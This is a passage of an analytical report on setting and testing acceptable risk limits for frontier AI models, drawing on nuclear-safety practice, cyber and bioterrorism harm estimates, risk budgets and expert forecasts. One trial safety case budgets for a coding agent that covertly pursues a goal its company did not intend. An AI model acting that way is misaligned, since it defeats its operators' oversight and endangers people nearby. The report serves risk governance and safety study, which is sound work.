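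It also helps to decide in advance what to do if a model exceeds the limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, proposes sorting models by expected harm into categories, each with its own safeguards. If no safeguard can reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy it.

The assessor then converts the estimate and the limit to the same unit and period. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the risk is constant, the yearly figure is:

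1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/5) ≈ 2.1%

A yearly average can hide a dangerous period. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a flaw in a model's safeguards lets anyone misuse it for two months. During those months the risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, and for the rest of the year it is zero. The total for the year is about 0.8 in 10,000, which meets the limit. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, would not allow a plant owner to justify a period of higher risk solely by averaging the risk over a longer period.

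A one-year period can also miss harm that takes longer to happen. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An assessor can allow for this by counting the eventual harm from every attempt that begins within the year.

### The mean or a high percentile

The regulator also has to decide which figure from an uncertain estimate must meet the limit. ONR asks for realistic or best estimates because its risk levels come from actual industrial data, and the American nuclear regulator uses mean values. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures can be enough to choose between safeguards.

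A high percentile sounds more cautious than a mean, but it can be a poor rule when the main uncertainty is whether a model has a capability at all. Model C adds 10,000 expected deaths a year if it has the capability, which has a probability of 8.3%, and none otherwise:

| Figure that must meet the limit | Model C's added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Median | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 0 |
| Mean | 830 |
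| 95th percentile | 10,000 |

With a limit of 500 deaths, Model C passes under a 90th-percentile rule but exceeds the limit by a factor of 20 under a 95th-percentile rule. A small change in the evidence can also reverse the result. If the probability of the capability falls from 5.1% to 4.9%, the 95th percentile drops from 10,000 deaths to zero, while the mean hardly changes.

A high percentile can also be a less strict test than the mean when an estimate has a long tail. In the earlier three-factor example with a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile is 280 times the product of the best guesses and the mean is 360 times that product, so a regulator who chose the percentile to be careful would be using the lower number.

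The mean is therefore the better main test, although it does not account for scenarios the assessor left out. Jackson and colleagues report a concern raised at their workshop that, for this reason, many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer that grows with the possible measurement error and the severity of the risk. For example, a regulator with a limit of 900 deaths a year could require estimates below 300. Model C's estimate of 830 would then be too high, even though it is under the limit.

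### Model C against existing limits

Spread over 8.2 billion people, 830 deaths a year is an average individual risk of about 1 in 10 million. That is a tenth of the 1 in 1 million that British regulators consider broadly acceptable for a member of the public.

Societal risk gives the opposite result. ONR's upper level for the chance of an accident at a nuclear site killing 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Model C's chance of leading to an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people is 1 in 2,400 a year, about 40 times as high.

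Limits on societal risk vary much more between industries than limits on individual risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities treat 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office sets that threshold at 1 in 1 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The table compares Model C with these limits, first without its safeguards and then with safeguards that leave 20% of attackers with useful help.

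| Yearly limit | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk, Britain: 1 in 1 million | 0.1 times the limit | 0.02 times |
| 1,000 deaths, British transport: 1 in 10,000 | 4 times | 0.8 times |
| 100 deaths, British nuclear site: 1 in 100,000 | 40 times | 8 times |
| 1,000 deaths, Swiss installations: 1 in 1 billion | 415,000 times | 83,000 times |

A developer free to choose any limit in this table could say that Model C, with its safeguards, meets an established limit for mass-casualty accidents. An opponent could truthfully reply that it exceeds another limit by a factor of 83,000. This is a good practical reason to agree on the limit before making the comparison.

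The individual limit is the least useful of the four for a danger spread across the world, because a low risk to each person can still add up to a very large number of deaths. A limit of 1 in 1 million, applied to everyone alive, would permit 8,200 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000, the level British regulators call unacceptable, the total would be 820,000. Individual limits protect people who live near a hazard from bearing an unfair share of the risk.

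An assessor can also work backwards from a limit to the evidence a developer would need. The capability would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.005, so to meet the nuclear site level without counting safeguards, the threshold-crossing probability would have to be:

(1 in 100,000) / 0.005 = 0.2%

Model C's probability is 8.3% after one negative test. With the error rates used earlier, it would take three more negative results to bring the probability below 0.2%, assuming none of the tests shared a weakness. The developer could instead improve the safeguards until only about 2.4% of attackers get useful help, if the probability stays at 8.3%. If 20% of attackers get useful help, a probability of 1% would be enough, and two more independent negative results would achieve that.

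### Whether a nuclear site is a fair comparison

ONR's figure covers accidents at one site, while people anywhere in the world can use Model C. If the world had 200 nuclear sites, each exactly at the upper level, the total chance of an accident killing at least 100 people would be 0.2% a year, about five times Model C's figure. Someone who accepts the nuclear industry on those terms could argue that rejecting Model C is inconsistent. Koessler and colleagues' general rule that narrower scopes should have stricter limits supports part of this argument, because a single site is a much narrower scope than the world.

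The argument is weaker when the number of deaths is considered. If each nuclear accident killed 100 people, the 200 sites would cause 0.2 expected deaths a year, compared with Model C's 830. Even if each accident killed 10,000 people, the figure would be 20. The limit for a site was also never meant for an event that kills 2 million people on average. The Dutch line described earlier permits an accident with at least 10,000 deaths once in 100 billion years, and Model C exceeds that by a factor of about 40 million.

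Comparing Model C with the whole nuclear industry gives one model an allowance that should cover all AI models. The estimate also covers only novices and only one kind of attack. It would be fairest to compare the combined estimate for all AI models with a worldwide limit for events of this size, but no regulator has set one.

The nuclear figure is also only guidance for inspectors and has no legal status. If an existing plant exceeds the upper level, ONR expects the owner to keep operating it only if they can show that no further risk reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a plan to reduce the risk. Exceeding the level by a factor of 40 is a strong reason to look closely at Model C, but it does not settle whether the model's risk is acceptable.

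### A cyber estimate against $1 billion

Anterola and colleagues compare an estimate with a reference figure for cybercrime. They divide the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack and estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, they start with 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They assume that AI adds a fifth as many attempts again, and that 12% of these succeed:

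16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Public access to the model adds an estimated $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten kinds of attack, or about 14% of the baseline. The paper compares this with the $1 billion in damage used in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, and the estimate is 68 times as high. The next table shows the added harm under different release conditions and baselines.

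| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
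| Internal use | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

To find how much a developer would have to restrict the model, they divide the reference by the estimate:

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

Safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what they have with public access. This threshold would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.74% with the highest.

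Exposure depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often monitoring misses them. Anterola and colleagues multiply these four shares and add leakage, such as stolen accounts or model weights. Suppose 10% of attackers get access, they can use 80% of the model's ability despite the safeguards, usage limits halve the number of attempts, and monitoring misses 30% of misuse. The product is 1.2%, which meets the target, but leakage of 0.5% would raise the total to 1.7%, so a developer with good controls on its own service could still miss the target because of theft.

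### What the cyber comparison leaves uncertain

Because the Californian law refers to a single incident, not a yearly total, Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. In their inputs, only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average cost above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country. For these, the inputs imply 0.0026 additional successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. The same AI model can therefore add $67.9 billion of harm a year while hardly changing the number of billion-dollar incidents.

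A limit on yearly cybercrime needs a separate justification. If a regulator copied the American nuclear objectives, which hold the added risk to 0.1% of comparable existing risks, the limit would be $500 million a year. Anterola and colleagues also calculate that meeting this limit would require exposure of about 0.74% of public access.

The estimate also depends little on whether the model can take over a network. For a model that takes over the simulated 32-step network in two of ten attempts instead of six, the total falls only to $55.9 billion. For one that never succeeds, it is still $49.9 billion, because 73% of the original total comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks by less skilled criminals. The result is therefore mainly evidence about widespread access to AI in general.

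Anterola and colleagues set most of these inputs themselves. They chose the ten rows so that the total would match the $500 billion baseline, and they give point estimates rather than distributions. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against phishing and other common attacks. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half of the added harm from less skilled criminals, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

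Another inconsistency affects most of that remainder. The estimate assumes that 60% of the added attacks on large companies' networks succeed, based on the simulated network, but multiplying the probabilities in their step-by-step table gives 8.4%. They report this sevenfold difference as an open problem. The added harm falls below the reference, to about $0.55 billion, only when the lower rate is combined with perfect defence against common crime and the lowest baseline. Their conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year is therefore fairly robust within their model. They make no equally strong claim about vetted access, where the added harm stays below the reference only if the assumed exposure values are roughly right.

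### Dividing a risk budget

Society bears the combined risk from all developers, as Caputo and colleagues stress, so each model's limit has to be a share of an overall limit. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic caused with the help of AI. It keeps half in reserve for scenarios nobody has modelled and divides the rest equally among five developers, who each get 1 in 100,000. If a developer splits its share equally between two models, and each model's share equally between attacks by novices and attacks by expert teams, each scenario gets 1 in 400,000. Model C's estimate of 1 in 2,400 is more than 160 times that limit and about four times the total the regulator allows.

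Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide a limit in a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The agent causes unacceptable harm if anyone dies, more than one person is injured or losses exceed $10 million. The company wants the probability of this over three months to stay below 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, and divides it by cause:

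| Cause of harm | Limit over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| – the agent covertly pursues a goal the company did not intend | 1 in 40,000 |
| – the agent makes a mistake | 1 in 40,000 |

The probability that at least one of several things happens is never higher than the sum of their probabilities. The total is therefore an upper bound even if the causes depend on one another, provided that the table covers every harmful scenario. Barrett and colleagues assign each scenario to a single branch to avoid counting it twice. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of the dominant cause. They have not yet tested this rule on mixed cases, which may be common. For example, an employee might sabotage a robot with an agent's help, and it isn't obvious which cause is dominant.

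The trial also shows how easily the parts of a budget can add up to more than the total. Barrett and colleagues divide harm from covert behaviour into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems. They haven't set shares for these two routes, but the claim about the robots' software is already assigned the whole 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other route. They describe the case as unfinished and note that the 1 in 10,000 has no derivation. The equal shares appear to have none either, so they are a convenient starting point rather than evidence that malice is as likely as everything else combined.

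A customer also can't rely on the developer's limit alone. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 covered severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit is $10 million, so the agent could meet Google DeepMind's standard and still be far too dangerous for RobotCorp.

Dividing a budget among developers is harder than dividing it among causes, because the same attacker could use any of several models. In the earlier series of five models, adding up each model's increase over a world without AI would count much of the harm more than once. A regulator who counted each model's full increase against the budget would therefore conclude much too early that the budget was used up.

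Counting only the harm each model adds to that from models already available avoids the double counting but favors whoever releases first. If the limit on total harm were 30 deaths a year, the first three models in the series would use 25, and the fourth would exceed the limit even though it added no more than the second. This would give developers a reason to hurry. Reserving shares in advance would remove that reason, but the regulator would have to guess how many developers there will be. Under either system, a developer that releases open weights can't give back its share, because it can't withdraw the model.

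A risk budget can also cover the parts of one system. *CENTRY* adds the maximum risks allowed for datasets, hardware and models to get a total, and updates estimates of how much of its limit each part is using. These updates could reveal a change in risk after release, but only if the assessor can tell which part a risk comes from. When a model learns something dangerous from its training data, the risk could be assigned to either the dataset or the model.

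The main advantage of a budget is that a developer can choose the cheapest way to meet it. If one safeguard cuts misuse by 10% for $500,000 and another does the same for $5 million, the developer can use the first. Caputo and colleagues also consider the alternative of having a regulator prescribe the safeguards for each category of risk. They think this might be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Protection against the theft of model weights may be worth requiring regardless of cost.

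### Who should set the total

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because a developer earns the revenue from its model, but most of the harm from an event such as an epidemic would fall on people outside the company. Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that deciding what risk other people must live with is political, even if the limit looks mathematical. Caputo and colleagues also want public deliberation and governments to decide how much risk to accept.

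The strongest practical objection is that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. But this is mainly a reason for them to estimate the risk together, and a developer's knowledge of its model doesn't entitle it to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

Governments also have a problem of jurisdiction, because an epidemic started with Model C could kill people in every country, but the regulator that set the model's limit would answer to voters in only one. An international limit would be fairer but much harder to agree on. In the meantime, developers set limits by default whenever they release a model, usually without stating a number. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the public debate early.

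Regulators have set acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people take in everyday life, copying limits from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method but the least convincing for AI, as the range of limits in the Model C table suggests. Koessler and colleagues think a systematic weighing of costs and benefits may be necessary because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

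### Whether benefits count

An AI model might help find a drug that saves more people than misuse of the model kills. A limit on harm alone would treat that model the same as an equally dangerous one with no benefits. Koessler and colleagues would account for benefits when setting the limit, by making it less strict for more useful activities, rather than when comparing a particular model with it. The timing matters because a developer whose model exceeds the limit can nearly always describe benefits large enough to excuse it.

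One method comes from maritime regulators, who estimate from aviation how much benefit society expects in return for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and apply that ratio to shipping. If the ratio were one death per $2 billion of revenue, Model C would need revenue of about $1.7 trillion a year to justify 830 expected deaths. Revenue misses much of the benefit AI might bring, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it. Revenue can also overstate the benefit if customers would have bought a similar model from someone else.

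Economists have tried a more general approach. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites growth models that trade safety against consumption, including work on when AI progress should continue and how much to spend on reducing its risks. These models can show how the answers depend on the value people place on survival, but a regulator would still need to know how much a particular AI model adds to growth.

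Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to consider benefits eventually but to concentrate on harm until the measurements improve. This is reasonable for setting a first limit, but leaving benefits out amounts to valuing them at zero. It also matters who receives the benefits, because most may go to a model's users and its developer's shareholders, while the risk of an epidemic extends to people who have never used AI.

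### Extinction and other unbounded harm

Expected harm is hard to use when the worst outcome has no clear upper limit. If everyone alive today died, the toll would be 8.2 billion, so a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million would add 820 expected deaths a year, about as many as for Model C. If the assessor also counts people who would otherwise have been born later, the toll could be many thousands of times larger. Even a tiny probability of extinction would then put every model over any ordinary limit, and the comparison could not help anyone choose between them.

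The assessor can count only people alive today, which keeps the number finite but leaves out the loss of future generations, which many people consider the worst part of extinction. A limit line like the Dutch one, extended to 8.2 billion deaths, would permit extinction about once in 67 sextillion years (67 followed by 21 zeros), and no test could show that a model meets this requirement.

Putting a price on the harm also fails, because nobody could compensate for the largest harms. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but larger ones are almost impossible to insure. At $8.75 million per death, an epidemic that killed 2 million people would cost $17.5 trillion. A developer could not pay that much, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to pay.

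A more workable option is to leave extinction out of the expected-harm total and set a separate limit on its probability. That would at least stop a very uncertain estimate for extinction from hiding differences in the other risks. The regulator would still have to choose the limit, and the assessor would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Caputo and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give a good estimate of even the severity of losing control of an AI system, because the possible outcomes vary so much.

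Some people would rather prohibit such risks than limit them. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some dangers as intolerable at any level. A prohibition removes the need to compare an estimate with a limit, but someone still has to decide which models it covers. A rule against any possibility of extinction could cover almost every advanced model.

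Nuclear regulation includes a standard that falls between a limit and a prohibition. For large or early releases of radioactive material, ONR expects plant owners to show that the sequence of events leading to a release is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. The plant must also have several layers of protection, even if the calculated frequency is low. An AI regulator could ask for the same kind of evidence about catastrophes on this scale. A developer could not meet that standard just by multiplying a few uncertain probabilities to get a small number.

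## Testing whether the estimate can be trusted

Smaller probabilities are harder to check. An assessor can ask another laboratory to repeat the test of Model C, and can hire people to attack the model's safeguards and count how often they get through. Police forces and developers can count attempts at misuse. These checks take weeks or years, but checking a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 by observation would take about 300,000 years.

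### How long someone would have to watch

An observer needs about 3/p years without an event to be 95% confident that its yearly probability is below p, because the chance of n years without the event, (1 − p)^n, falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/p. Nuclear engineers can shorten the wait by pooling data across reactors, since 400 reactors provide 400 reactor-years of experience every year. Assessors estimating the chance of a worldwide epidemic can't pool data this way because there is only one world to observe.

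If Model C has the capability, it causes an extra epidemic about once in 200 years. It would therefore take 600 years without an extra epidemic to show with 95% confidence that the model lacks the capability. Ten years without one would lower the probability that it has the capability only from 8.3% to 7.9%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the same problem for software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. For a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who began with no idea of its failure rate, they derive:

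P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, or 114,000 years. An observer with good reasons to trust the program can start from a stronger belief, but then the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median of a million hours before failure but will test for only 1,000 must already believe in that median before testing begins.

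Even when many copies of a system are tested at once, a rare failure can take too long to observe. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000.

The exception is a system that gets few inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a testing time of 16 days. Developers can test some AI safeguards this way. A developer can send three million forbidden requests to the filter that screens them, and if the filter stops every one, its failure rate on such requests is below one in a million with 95% confidence. But attackers look for requests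 unlike those in the test, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Repairing weaknesses one by one also brings diminishing returns, because testers find the most common faults first. In test data from a command and control system, the program's total running time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times the updated estimate at the 130th. A developer who patches a safeguard after each successful attack can expect similar diminishing returns.

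Developers might prefer to cite their record. Suppose a company's last ten models caused no catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts, again for someone who starts with no other information:

P(next success) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten models without a catastrophe, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next model won't cause one, so the chance that it will is 1 in 12. Few people would put the risk that high, but they would need reasons beyond the record to justify a lower estimate. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the last ten, but developers release new models because those models can do more.

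### When the argument is wrong

Since observation can't establish a very low probability, an assessor has to argue for it, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own reasoning is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that a decision-maker needs is:

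P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The second term is the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. In the next table, the chance of a flaw is 1%, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 1,000.

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
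| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

A 1% chance of a flaw barely affects the first estimate, but it makes the last one 10,000 times too low. As long as that chance stays at 1%, the result cannot fall below 1 in 100,000, even if the report gives a smaller number.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results. Careful work on AI risk also contains slips, such as the mismatched rates for presidential assassination plots in Righetti's bioterrorism report.

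Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's calculations from errors in its model of the situation and in the theory behind the model. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Someone assessing an AI model who overlooks a route to harm makes the same kind of mistake, and checking the multiplication will not reveal it.

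The main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year, using about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimate. Physicists did find a flaw in the analysis, but only after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so the conclusion was still right, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

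The same correction can change the verdict on Model C. Suppose it has passed four tests, which bring the probability of the capability down to about 0.08% and the yearly chance of an extra epidemic to 1 in 240,000. That is comfortably within the British nuclear limit of 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that all four tests share a weakness that makes them worthless, the assessor is back at the 30% prior in that case, and the yearly chance becomes:

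0.99 × (1 in 240,000) + 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.005 ≈ 1 in 52,000

Model C is now over the limit. For it to stay within the limit, the developer would have to show that the chance of a shared weakness is below about 0.4%. The correction matters much less for the original estimate of 1 in 2,400, which rises only to about 1 in 1,900 even with a 10% chance that the single test was worthless.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives a probability of one in a billion, extra uncertainty tends to raise it, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an ordinary estimate. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise one in a billion to one in a million, the overall figure is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

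The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black hole it produced would decay. They also argued that if stable black holes of this kind were dangerous, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could argue separately that a model lacks a dangerous capability and that its safeguards would stop misuse even if it had one. The gain is smaller if the same team tested both claims with the same methods.

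### How the nuclear predictions turned out

Nuclear power is the best test of such calculations, because its engineers published probabilities in the 1970s and accidents followed. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) carried out an outside review of Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they judged the study's method sound but could not tell whether its estimate for core melts was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much.

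The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look too high. It had also handled single causes that disable several systems at once poorly, which made the risk look too low. The reviewers doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes add almost nothing, and thought that fault and event trees could not be complete, even in principle. Interviewed on television for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but said that nobody could measure whether they were. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* later concluded that the Rasmussen study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

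The accidents have since provided a rough measurement. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collect several estimates of how often reactor cores have suffered damage worldwide. The result depends on what one counts:

| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| All core damage in reactors ever connected to a grid | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
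| A shorter list, with three separate reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |

Rasmussen's team had estimated 1 in 20,000, so accidents have been between four and 15 times as frequent as predicted. At the predicted rate, the 15,400 reactor-years behind the middle row should have produced 0.77 accidents. The chance of three or more would have been about 4%, and the chance of six or more about one in 7,000. The one-in-7,000 figure exaggerates how badly the estimate failed, because one tsunami damaged all three reactors at Fukushima.

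Siu and colleagues, in a report for the NRC, reply that such averages treat all reactors as identical and unchanging. Risk estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,500 per year, and owners changed their plants after Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's estimate was also for American plants, while four of the six accidents in the middle row happened abroad. These differences are real, and a world average can't give the risk of a particular plant. But someone can offer the same defence after every accident, and if it is always accepted, no accident record could count against a prediction. Siu and colleagues do concede that a large gap between the record and the models should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

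The inputs to nuclear risk estimates have proved more accurate than the totals. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates analysts used for individual components generally agree with operating experience, and that early expert guesses about how often accidents begin were too high. Many of the corrections added things that analysts had left out. Analysts began to model fires in detail only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and a French study later showed that, in some conditions, a shut-down reactor can be about as likely to suffer core damage as one running at full power. An AI estimate could fail in the same way if it gets every listed step about right but omits an important route to harm.

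### Learning from near misses

The review by Lewis and colleagues also led the NRC to start a programme in 1979 to learn more from accidents that almost happened. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts take an actual failure and calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the failure would have led to core damage. For example, if a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators, the calculation covers the further failures that would have been needed to damage the core.

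*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the remaining 24. An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The last precursor with a conditional probability of 1 in 1,000 or more occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

Adding up these probabilities gives a rough check on a risk model long before an accident. Suppose 100 reactors have eleven precursors in a year, ten with a conditional probability of 1 in 100,000 and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The sum is 0.0011, or about 1 in 90,000 per reactor per year. If the plants' own assessments put core damage at 1 in 10 million, something is wrong with those assessments. The check is only partly independent, because analysts also use a risk model to calculate the conditional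 probabilities.

Nobody collects near misses for AI as systematically. For Model C, a programme of this kind could record:

| Part of the harm model | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempts | people whom developers, laboratory suppliers or police find trying to cause an epidemic |
| Help from the model | forbidden requests that got past the safeguards, and how much the answers would have helped |
| Monitoring | time between a safeguard's failure and its discovery |
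| Theft | attempts to steal the model's weights, including failed ones |
| Success | how far each person got, and what stopped them |

Such records could test even the weakest input in Righetti's bioterrorism model, the share of people who would try. If people without the necessary skills try as often as those who have them, the inputs imply about five AI-assisted attempts a year worldwide. If the true rates are 30 times lower, there would be about one every six years. Five years of records could be enough to distinguish these two rates if investigators discover a reasonable share of the plots.

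The data for such tests are poor so far. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that near misses that could stand in for AI catastrophes are not well documented. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether an attacker used AI, and sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. The participants suggested a neutral body to collect reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. An AI version would need legal protection for those who report, since a developer that discloses a failed safeguard might otherwise be sued.

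### How accurate the estimators are

Until such records exist, many of the inputs come from people's judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. But a different expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

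Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The survey of 272 experts counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equally grave social harm such as the collapse of democracy. The other panel counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. An assessor who took a probability from one survey and a death toll from the other could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

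The larger survey is at least partly testable. If the 18 risks were independent, the panel's answers would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030. If the risks overlap completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the 85% figure but only weak evidence against the 21.5% figure. The survey describes its figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

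Most evidence of forecasting accuracy comes from questions that can be answered soon. Superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial described earlier better than subject experts did, but forecasters had also expected several AI capabilities to arrive years later than they actually arrived. Some workshop participants thought good generalists could compete with specialists on certain questions. It is still unclear whether generalists can judge how much a model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

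AI models have become good forecasters too. In July 2026 one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute's AIRO dashboard takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The table compares the dashboard's September 2026 forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with the expert panel's answers to a similar question.

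| By | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models assumed faster AI progress over the following six months, their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Forecasting skill on ordinary questions does not show that these estimates are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 0.1%. If both seem equally credible today, a century without a catastrophe would shift the odds only to about 52:48 in favor of the lower estimate. Jackson and colleagues add that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

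An assessor can still check whether forecasts fit together. The models' 0.01% for the first 12 months leaves 0.46% for the next three years and four months, or about 0.14% a year. Either the forecasts imply that the yearly risk jumps about fourteenfold after the first 12 months, or they are inconsistent. Both possibilities need explaining before anyone uses the figures. An assessor can't compare the dashboard's forecasts of smaller harms directly with Model C's 830 deaths, because those forecasts also count economic damage, with $220 billion treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

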